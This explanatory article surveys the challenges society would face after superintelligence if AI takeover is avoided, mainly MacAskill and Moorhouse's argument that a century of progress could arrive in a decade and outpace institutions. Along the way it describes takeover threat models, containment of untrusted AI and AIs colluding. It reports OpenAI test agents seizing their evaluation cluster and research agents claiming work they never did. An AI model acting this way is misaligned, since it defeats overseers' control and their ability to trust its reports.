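# Challenges for society after superintelligence if AI takeover is avoided

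## Superintelligence without an AI takeover

Most discussion of the dangers of very advanced AI is about machines more capable than people escaping human control and taking over. A smaller literature covers what would still go wrong if people built such machines and no machine took over. The problems it describes include new weapons, dictators whose armies never mutiny, mass unemployment, and software that may be able to suffer. Writers on the subject argue that speed makes all of these problems worse, because many could arrive within a few years, while parliaments, courts and treaties work more slowly.

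### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as skilled people. An AGI could keep a firm's accounts one month, then study contract law and draft the firm's leases the next. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) set the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

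Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes something close to it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He calls it "powerful AI" and summarizes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed.

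An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in total AI capability, driven partly by AI doing AI research. Suppose one generation of models takes a year to help produce the next, which is better at research and takes only six months to help produce its own successor. If this pattern continued for a few more generations, human researchers would no longer be able to keep up. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and that a generation able to build its successor on its own might be a year or two away.

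An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour are those its developers or users intend. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. These agents were not aligned, because OpenAI wanted to measure what they could do and did not want them running the test. The intentions need not be good, so a model that drafts a plan for rigging an election because its owner asked for one is aligned.

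There are two distinct kinds of takeover. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes and people cannot win it back. For example, the systems that run factories, networks and weapons might refuse an order to shut down, and nobody could enforce it. In a human takeover, a person or small group uses obedient AI to seize control that others cannot reverse. A president might, for instance, replace officers who would refuse an unlawful order with AI systems that would obey it. These systems would not be seeking power for themselves, and better alignment would only make them more useful to the president.

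### An assumption, and a generous one

Assuming that AI takeover is avoided makes it easier to examine the other challenges, but the assumption is not a forecast. On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano, who co-invented the method of training chatbots from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant a situation in which anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems, including Donald Trump, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Christiano puts the chance at something like a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes for much better odds because he does not expect the world to take the very fastest path, but he still calls the risk exceptionally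 high under realistic policies.

These figures don't come from a model, and Christiano told the audience that any number is a subjective opinion. His own estimates have varied. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. So "high" need not mean "more likely than not", though he may also have grown more worried in the meantime. Over two months, his estimate of the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating rose from a half to about two thirds.

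Even a 50% chance of an AI takeover leaves a 50% chance of avoiding one, and a 15% chance leaves 85%. Both are high enough to make it worth asking what a world without a takeover would look like.

### How a takeover might be avoided

The challenges society would face depend a good deal on how people avoided a takeover. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from the goals of staying safe from a loss of control and gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligence. He calls it solving the problem when people build full superintelligent agents and achieve both goals, "handling" it when they use such agents only in restricted ways, and "avoiding" it when they do not build them at all. The solved case covers different situations, because an AI can be aligned to its owner or to something wider. It also matters whether there is one dominant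 system or several.

If AI is aligned to its owner's wishes, as paying customers want, its effects depend on who the owner is. Amodei compares a malleable AI population to a country of mercenaries, which would give a terrorist who gained access a staff of experts and give a dictator even greater capabilities. Two governments with opposed aims could still go to war even if each had a perfectly obedient AI. An AI's obedience to its owner also doesn't protect people who own no such system.

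An AI aligned to broader values, such as the good of everyone it affects, would refuse to help with the coup. But someone has to choose those values, and may choose badly. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (2019), a list kept by Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo, has several entries on this problem. One is "premature value lock-in", which means freezing today's idea of the good into a machine that then acts on it indefinitely. An AI built in 1700 to follow the respectable opinion of its makers would have accepted slavery. A system that overrules its users for the general good has also taken some control from them. Carlsmith's 2024 notes include, among the ways to avoid a bad takeover, making sure that the takeover "is somehow OK".

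Developers who trust neither a superintelligent AI's goals nor their own ability to identify them could contain it, for example by cutting it off from the internet, giving it narrow tasks and having people or weaker models check its output. They would lose some of the AI's benefits. Carlsmith points out that if the sustainability of this path depends on those benefits, containment may not be enough in the long run. Although a proof or a piece of code can be easy to check, advice on how to draft a constitution or share the gains from automation is not, so a contained AI is least useful for the political problems that remain. A rival who loosens the restraints also gets more work out of the same AI.

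Several AI systems might instead hold one another in check, as great powers sometimes do. At the suggestion of a reader, William Saunders, Dai added a warning that people could learn to align one AI with one human and still fail when many humans with many AIs have to live together. The problem is competition. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe countries that grow faster by cutting corners on safety or ethics, which leads more scrupulous countries to lower their standards to keep up. People might hand over one job after another to AI to avoid falling behind, and end up with little influence over anything even though no AI system has seized power. This is usually called gradual disempowerment. The balance between AIs also lasts only as long as they find it better to watch each other than to collude.

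The remaining option is to stop just short of superintelligence, but the halt would have to last. Carlsmith observes that people must either prevent superintelligent agents from ever being built or eventually face the original problem again. In January 2026 Amodei thought a halt untenable because authoritarian states would continue if companies in democracies stopped, and he saw no way to persuade or force those states to do the same. A halt at AGI would also leave a company able to run a million copies of a skilled worker, which is enough to disrupt a labour market or help a weapons programme.

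These cases can also coexist. One laboratory may have an AI that obeys its chief executive, while another isolates a model it does not trust and a government tries to negotiate a pause with both laboratories.

### The all-or-nothing view

On one view, the challenges that would remain without an AI takeover need no separate thought, because either people fail to align superintelligence and lose control for good, or they succeed and the aligned superintelligence solves everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "all or nothing" view and say it is common among people who expect superintelligence. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes for it.

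The citations support the all-or-nothing view unevenly. Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that smarter-than-human AI matters more than other AI issues, and *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) argues that this is because the value at stake lies there. One can accept this premise of the all-or-nothing view without accepting the rest. Barnes's post, *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, is doubtful support because it weighs reasons to expect utopia against reasons to expect dystopia if humanity survives. One of the reasons to expect dystopia is that AI might let a single sociopath steer society. The binary claims appear in the comments below the post.

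In one exchange there, a commenter argued that if people are still around, their AI is probably aligned, since aligned AI keeps everyone alive and misaligned AI usually does not. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment has a 30% chance and that people survive misaligned AI 5% of the time. Then misaligned AI accounts for only about a tenth of the futures with survivors. The other person thought full alignment extremely unlikely and near misses fairly survivable, with people alive but shut out of something important to a good life. With a 2% chance of alignment and a 30% chance of surviving misaligned AI, misaligned AI accounts for about 94% of those futures. The all-or-nothing view holds only if near misses are rare, and nobody has measured how rare they are.

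Part of the dispute is over what "alignment" means. Carlsmith recalls in the 2024 notes that reading Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom left an image of alignment as building AI that people would happily give almost any amount of power. In that sense, the view is nearly true by definition, because an AI fit to hold that much power would presumably use it well on war, poverty and other problems. Carlsmith considers this the wrong standard. If alignment has its weaker and more usual meaning, that an AI does what its developers or users intend, the second half of the view no longer follows. It then depends on whether the people giving instructions ask for the right things in time, and whether they could leave the remaining problems to such an AI is a large, separate question.

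### How the contrary view grew

Dai drew up the 2019 list in a couple of hours. The idea was that if none of its items happened, AI would mostly no longer be an existential risk. Many of the items could happen even if AI is aligned. AI under human control might cause ethical disasters before its owners reach moral maturity, or a narrow ideological group might come to control it. By 2021 the list also included persuasion tools that wreck public judgement and narrow AI that makes weapons of mass destruction cheap. The list was useful for showing how many separate ways there were to fail, but it has no probabilities and little order, and Dai acknowledges that some entries are causes or subtypes of others.

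Holden Karnofsky's overview on the blog Cold Takes, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, looks only for issues where the handling of AI's arrival could leave the future durably and dramatically different. Karnofsky uses this test to answer the sensible objection that if AI merely speeds up science, the world gets the same future sooner and has nothing special to prepare for. Besides misalignment, he lists power imbalances between countries, how people use early AI, new forms of digital life, policies that persist through the change, and the pace of change itself. He sums up that "we're not ready for this". He partly accepts the all-or-nothing view, since the other issues seem irrelevant if misaligned AI defeats humanity, and this is one reason he kept misalignment as his main concern.

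In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse made the argument that connects the items. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would compress a century of technical progress into less than a decade, and that human decision-making would not speed up to match. They explicitly argue against the all-or-nothing view, and they discuss AI takeover only briefly, saying that others have covered it.

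MacAskill went further in Forethought's *Better Futures* by separating surviving from flourishing. He thinks, roughly, that we have a better than 80% chance of surviving this century and that the future, if we survive, will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Expected value is the chance of survival times how good the future is given survival, so making survival certain would multiply it by less than 1.25, while ensuring the best feasible future if we survive would multiply it by more than ten. Using Christiano's 50% estimate would raise the first multiplier only to two. This doesn't refute Karnofsky's priorities, because having room to improve the future doesn't mean we know how to, and the 10% estimate is very uncertain.

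By January 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, had taken up the idea. He sorts the risks into five groups, and only the first concerns AI with hostile aims of its own. The next three are misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, and economic disruption. The last covers indirect effects and "unknown unknowns", and he introduces it by supposing that people have dealt with the other four. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully.

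### What counts as a grand challenge

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the developments that matter most "grand challenges". A development qualifies if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1% of the difference between the value of immediate, painless human extinction and the value of a civilisation in which everyone has perfect moral motivation and cooperates to bring about the best outcome. The calculation uses the probabilities an idealised observer would hold at the time, given the evidence, and values from the correct theory of value or, if there is none, from the one people would prefer on reflection.

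The threshold of 0.1% is deliberately low. Suppose a technology might let a totalitarian regime seize 1% of all resources for ever, that value is proportional to resources, and that the regime's share would be worth nothing. If good policy lowers the chance of the seizure by ten percentage points, it saves an expected 0.1% of total value, so the technology just meets the threshold.

Losing 1% of resources would not qualify as an existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, because the other 99% would remain. MacAskill and Moorhouse's term also differs from existential risk in how it treats probability. A stable world dictatorship that faced a remote chance of revolution would, strictly speaking, leave humanity's potential intact, but most of the expected value would be gone, and they want a term that counts this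 loss. Their term also works for someone who cares only about the next few decades, because the same test can be applied to that period alone. It also covers opportunities that people might waste, such as great material abundance.

Nobody can consult the idealised observer, of course, so whether a given development clears 0.1% remains a matter of judgement.

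## A century of technical change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technical progress into less than ten years. They therefore expect many of the grand challenges to arrive close together, which would make them harder to handle than if they came one at a time. To illustrate this pace, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* fits the century since 1925 into the decade after 1925. In that timeline, a pilot makes the first nonstop Pacific flight in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926, and the first atomic bomb goes off about 200 days later.

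The decade they have in mind starts soon after AI matches human researchers, whenever that happens.

### Two growth rates

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this figure from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It is probably too high for the long run, because the population that supplies the researchers grows by only about 1% a year.

They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. They estimate its growth from trends as of early 2025. Developers were putting about 4.5 times more computation into the largest training runs each year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together these raised "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. The computing power available for running finished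 models grew about 2.5 times a year. If developers used all the training gains to reduce the computation needed to run models of a fixed ability, they could run ten times as many copies on the same chips each year, and 25 times as many with the new chips included.

The step from better training to cheaper running is the weakest part of this calculation. Price trends support it. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-3.5, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. But a footnote in the paper gives a less generous ratio, in which four times the effective training compute halves the cost of running a model. On that ratio, AI research effort would grow about eightfold a year. Growth could also be faster than 25-fold, because techniques applied after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, might add another factor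 of three, and developers might prefer smarter AI researchers to more of them.

A newer estimate from Google DeepMind is similar. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), rising investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times) to estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, which it describes as at the low end of published figures. All of these rates are far above 4%.

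Fast growth in AI research adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work. Suppose there are ten million human researchers, roughly the true number, and AI does the work of another 100,000. After a year of 25-fold growth, AI does the work of 2.5 million researchers, and total effort has risen by about 24%. After another year of the same growth, AI does the work of 62.5 million, and total effort has grown more than fivefold since the year before.

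MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match human research effort within two decades and could well do so within a few years. Their evidence dates from March 2025. In early 2023 GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, and 18 months later the best models outscored experts. Models also matched specialists on self-contained machine-learning problems with a time limit of up to about four hours. The length of task they could usually complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, month-long tasks would become feasible in three to six years. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledged that these test problems were well defined and gave quick feedback, whereas researchers have to choose their questions and often wait days for a result.

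How fast AI research effort grows after parity depends on how much room for growth is left. In the conservative case, power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing. Algorithms still improve 2.5 times a year and computing power for running models doubles each year, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times over a decade. In the aggressive case, research effort keeps growing 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion times over a decade.

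The aggressive case includes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the improved AI then improves it again, without needing more chips. Such loops often don't lead to runaway growth. The Xerox photocopier presumably helped Xerox's engineers design better photocopiers, but each improvement sped up the next one only slightly. For the AI loop to keep accelerating progress, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there's a roughly even chance that the loop will accelerate progress. Genewein and colleagues point out that friction usually flattens explosive growth in finite systems into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows at what point AI progress would begin to level off.

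### What research effort buys

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth = αS^λA^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, measured by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. "Growth" is the yearly percentage rise in A. S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

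The exponent λ accounts for duplication, since researchers working at the same time sometimes repeat each other's work. With λ = 0.75, a hundred times the effort makes progress only about 30 times faster. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. With β = 2.4, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth from a fixed research effort by a factor of more than five. β is so high because Bloom and colleagues found that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold from 1930 while the rate of progress stayed roughly constant.

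Growth stays steady when the increase in research effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. This requires λ times the growth rate of S to equal β times the growth rate of A. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Over a century, that multiplies productivity by about 3.5.

A tenfold speed-up in technical progress means growth of 12.5% a year. Research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, to reach that pace. It must then grow 40% a year to maintain it, because researchers would be using up the easy ideas ten times faster. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies research effort by about 29, so the total increase is a factor of 21.5 × 29, or a little over 600.

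AI research effort would grow over the decade rather than jump on the first day. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if it grew smoothly, it would have to double about every year, increasing roughly a thousandfold, to produce a century of progress in ten years. In their conservative case, effort grows ten-million-fold, which they calculate would multiply productivity by about 50 and produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade. Solving the equation in continuous time raises the growth required for a century of progress to about 2,700-fold and lowers the conservative result to about 280 years.

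The arithmetic is sound, but the exponents come from a period when research effort grew about twentyfold, and the argument applies them to ten-million-fold growth. Duplication could get much worse at that scale. It could also be milder among AI researchers than among people, because some apparent duplication may come from less able people joining the profession as it expands, which would not happen with copies of one model.

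### Experiments, equipment and waiting

The calculation so far includes only the thinking involved in research. A biologist also needs cells, reagents and a free incubator, and adding a million AI researchers would not make the cells divide faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse deal with scarce equipment by splitting research effort into thought, C, and physical inputs, P, so that S = C^0.7 × P^0.3. The 0.7 is roughly the share of research spending that goes on labour in US data. If the physical inputs did not grow at all for a decade, the initial jump in thought would have to be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and the yearly growth after it about 57% instead of 40%. That multiplies out to roughly 7,400 times the present effort. The paper allows 10,000, which its conservative case exceeds by a factor of a thousand. (A later passage gives the conservative case as ten billion-fold, but fivefold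 yearly growth makes it ten million.)

This formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If laboratories stayed at their present size, ten million times as much thinking would still count as about 80,000 times the research effort. That is plausible in a field with a lot of unanalysed data, but much less plausible in one where every new result needs an hour on a particular telescope. If research needs thinking and equipment in roughly fixed proportions, equipment limits progress, and more AI researchers add almost nothing.

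Work that must happen in sequence is a more serious problem for the argument. A drug company can't design its second trial until it has seen the results of the first. In a footnote that credits the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different equation, growth = θ ln(S), where S is research effort and θ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in effort now adds the same amount to growth, because AI researchers do the parallel work first and then increasingly have to wait. Multiplying effort by ten million raises growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about a 13-fold increase. This is only slightly above the tenfold target, so in their words "the case no longer seems clear", especially as the equation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

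The result is weaker than the footnote suggests, because in the conservative case effort reaches ten million times its starting level only at the end of the decade. Progress over the decade averages about seven times today's rate, which gives about 70 years of progress, compared with about 130 in the aggressive case. So if sequential work matters as much as this equation implies, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires effort to grow much faster than in the conservative case, and faster still if ideas become harder to find.

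MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century in a decade more likely than not. They point out that progress is an average over fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance very quickly even if particle physics made no progress. Averaging helps their case less than it seems to, because a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did. They partly concede this in another footnote. Their better reply is that researchers would choose scarce experiments much more carefully. If a laboratory can run only a hundred experiments this year, it could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on picking the best hundred and analysing the results. Investors would also have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories.

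### AI as a normal technology

Even if researchers made a century's worth of discoveries in ten years, people would still have to put them to use, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the delay to come at this stage. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and objects to treating it as something like a separate species. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a 2026 interview, Yascha Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says AI may transform work on the scale of the industrial revolutions, but expects this to take decades because so much has to go right before a capable model leads to a useful change in the economy.

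They also deny that AGI is a milestone. *At a glance*, the index to their newsletter, summarizes this as the claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't depend on such a threshold, because in it the growth of total research effort speeds up over a few years as AI's share rises. The two sides disagree more about adoption. Productivity, the A in the growth equation, rises only when hospitals, builders and other users adopt what researchers have invented. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years, which would delay the fast decade without preventing it. If most inventions instead took 30 years to be adopted, productivity would grow much more slowly than discovery.

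Slow adoption would give societies more time to deal with some grand challenges than with others. A new building method changes little until thousands of firms and planning offices accept it, while a new weapon can have a large effect once a single government or terrorist group adopts it.

### How well AI did research in late 2026

The most striking recent evidence is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and released it on 20 November 2026. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.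 In his announcement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he steered the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Yudkowsky noted that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

This fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation that progress would speed up most in fields that depend on reasoning alone. Mathematics needs no slow experiments and no scarce equipment apart from computers, so the proof is little evidence of how much these needs would slow other sciences. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

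AI research is the field that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and the results there are mixed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. The model designs each experiment, a separate coding agent with fixed abilities runs it, and the model decides what to try next. The study compared models with the best human attempt on each problem, from a group of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores using 2.3 times less computing for experiments, at about a thirtieth of the cost. This efficiency advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

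TasteVal is the best direct evidence so far for the reply that AI would make better use of scarce experiments. But it covers only eight problems, and the uncertainty range for the 2.3 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage may be small. Models were reaching a given result with far less computing, but their final scores, the best results they could reach, kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The benchmark also supplies the problems, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find a question worth asking.

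AI does worse when researchers leave more of the work to it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's latest test, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology newsletter, August 2026), AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars to work on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent. When their own automated reviews found faults, they mostly added caveats. The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, but the records of what the agents did support the verdict.

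In two tests from October 2026, AI agents fell short of the standard set by human researchers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's improvement. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, reports on nine agents that each wrote 15 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists whose work they continued, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Someone has to read such papers to find these faults, so even cheap AI research can take up human researchers' time.

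OpenAI's own figures fall in between. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). The company said people were still central to AI development.

These results suggest that AI outperforms most human researchers on problems where a computer can check the answer, but is still much worse than them at work that requires judging whether a project is worth continuing. That is not parity in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sense, which covers almost all the mental work of research. The results don't refute their argument, because the decade of rapid progress they describe starts only once AI reaches parity.

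Even a small share of work that AI can't speed up would limit the overall speed-up. Suppose AI made nine tenths of a project instantaneous, but the last tenth, say growing and testing samples, took as long as before. The project would take a tenth of the time, and more AI wouldn't shorten it further. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires this same tenfold speed-up, so the work AI can't accelerate could make up at most about a tenth of the total, unless researchers also found ways to shorten it or skip some of the tests.

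It is still uncertain when AI will do the whole job. Genewein and colleagues think AGI may come within reach in the next decade or less, but also that progress with current methods could reach its limits by the end of this decade. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that no one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A later date would not in itself slow progress in the decade after parity, but it would make MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case more relevant, because in 2025 they expected training runs to hit power limits well within ten years. That case also falls short when much of the work has to happen in sequence.

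### The industrial explosion

Human labour currently limits how much equipment can be built and used. A firm that keeps buying machines, for example, eventually runs out of workers to operate them. If AI and robots could do nearly all skilled physical work, they could mine the ore, build the factories and assemble more robots, so physical output could keep doubling without more human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion. It would also provide more laboratories, power stations and chips for research.

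Estimates of how fast output would double depend on the example used. MacAskill and Moorhouse first consider an automated factory that takes two years to build a copy of itself. If three quarters of such factories were doing so at any time, their number would double about every two and a half years. They get a faster figure from a robot that costs $100,000 and works around the clock. If it did the work of five employees earning $50,000 a year each, it could pay for itself in under six months. But that estimate assumes today's wages, and the return on each robot would fall as millions of them competed for the same work.

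Binder uses better data, from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He adds the robots and chips needed to replace the workers, then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested its output. He finds that it could double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Binder assumes AGI that can control robots, but no new technology and no superintelligence. His growth estimate is probably low in one respect, because the 2017 production methods were designed for human workers.

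Those rates assume an automated economy already exists, and building one would take time. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production now doubles about every three years on average, and a shortage of high-precision reducers, a type of gearing, would cap humanoid robots at roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects the cap to rise as suppliers respond to demand, but output can't grow much faster than its current trend until new factories open.

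Some estimated doubling times are much shorter than Binder's. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. They describe a progression from AI directing human workers, through machines that reproduce themselves, to manufacturing that places individual atoms. Fruit flies are evidence that very short doubling times are physically possible, since they have brains, digestion and limbs and can double their total mass in less than a week. A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion* pointed out that biological speeds aren't necessarily an upper limit, because evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design. But fruit flies eat rich food that other organisms have already made, whereas an industrial economy has to start from rock and sunlight. No known law of physics forbids a doubling time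 of a week, but nobody has shown how to build the machines.

Raw materials probably wouldn't stop the growth early on. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that people produce energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Binder finds that mining makes up about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would matter little. Oil would run short, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

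Jobs that robots can't do are less of an obstacle here than in research. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers. Extra workers can't shorten a clinical trial in the same way. Regulation could slow the build-out, but Binder doubts that every country would stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer than the others within a few years.

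## Why institutions may fall behind

If technology advanced ten times faster, elections would still happen every four or five years, and a court would still need weeks to hear a complicated fraud trial. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration. If every process sped up by the same factor, the same events would just happen sooner. But faster research doesn't make people think or learn faster, so speeding up technology has much the same effect as slowing down the people who have to deal with it.

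### The missile crisis in 31 hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed version of the century since 1925 speeds up politics as well as technology. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

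Kennedy and his advisers used the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis partly to change their minds. Many of them first wanted to bomb the missile sites, and they settled on a naval blockade only after several days of argument. Robert F. Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the discussions and later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different course, "filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgement of one crisis.

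In this version of history, the crisis is shorter, so people have less time to deliberate. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version that is closer to what they expect. Technology advances from 1925 to 2025 at its real speed, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of the usual time. Ministers still have to understand antibiotics, television and the hydrogen bomb, and they make more blunders because they have less time to think.

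The comparison is slightly exaggerated. Most people spend little of their waking time on public decisions, so a society under pressure could spend more. Kennedy's advisers put most other business aside for 13 days, but they could hardly have done that for a new crisis every month.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and norms that govern it. It is much older than AI. For example, a parliament might spend five years on a privacy law for desktop computers and pass it just as most people start carrying phones that record their location.

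Passing laws earlier doesn't fully solve the problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in which a technology is easy to control only before anyone knows its effects. In 1910 a city could have kept cars out of its centre with little disruption, but few people foresaw smog and sprawl. By 1960 these effects were plain, but many people lived miles from work and needed a car to get there.

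Faster technology can make this dilemma much worse. Suppose a new chemical takes 20 years to become indispensable to industry, and its harm to health appears after ten. Regulators then have ten years to ban it before industry can't do without it. Now suppose automated firms make it indispensable in two years. The harm still takes ten years to appear, because people don't fall ill any faster, and by then industry has depended on the chemical for eight years. Better simulations might reveal some harms in advance, but they would probably help more with chemicals than with, say, new methods of political persuasion, whose effects depend on how millions of people react to them and to each other.

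Some scientists already think AI is close to becoming hard to steer. In September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, asked its president to treat the pace of AI development as an emergency. According to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*, they warned that by the time the situation is obvious to the wider public, "it may be too late to act". Almost 200 researchers had signed the appeal when the article was published. Their evidence was mainly AI's progress in mathematics, from which they inferred that progress was probably as strong in fields such as cybersecurity and the development of biological weapons.

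### A backlog of decisions

Unsettled questions pile up when they arrive faster than institutions can settle them. For example, if a century brought 20 evenly spaced major decisions, such as which countries may have nuclear weapons or whether companies may patent genes, one would arrive every five years. Institutions that took four years to settle each one would finish a year before the next arrived, so no backlog would form.

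If the same 20 decisions came up within ten years, one every six months, institutions that still needed four years for each would settle only two and get halfway through a third in that time. To keep up, they would have to work eight times faster. If they took the decisions in order at their old pace, they would settle the last one about 70 years after it came up.

Real institutions have some ways to avoid falling behind. Different bodies can work at the same time, so a drug regulator needn't wait for arms-control negotiators to finish. Eight bodies that each take four years over a decision can make as many decisions as one body that takes six months over each. But this works only if the decisions are independent, and the largest ones tend to need the same cabinet, parliament or head of government. Leaders can also start with the most urgent questions, but the others don't stay open while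 they wait. If a parliament hasn't decided who may sell a technology, the first company to sell it settles the question for the time being.

### A vaccine meeting and a hacked health portal

Fixed schedules can cause delays even when everyone is in a hurry. After Pfizer and BioNTech announced the results of the final trials of their COVID vaccine, almost a month passed before the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on whether to authorise it for emergency use. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this was possibly because the agency must announce advisory committee meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 15 days ahead. That rule accounts for only about half of the wait, and officials also needed time to examine the data.

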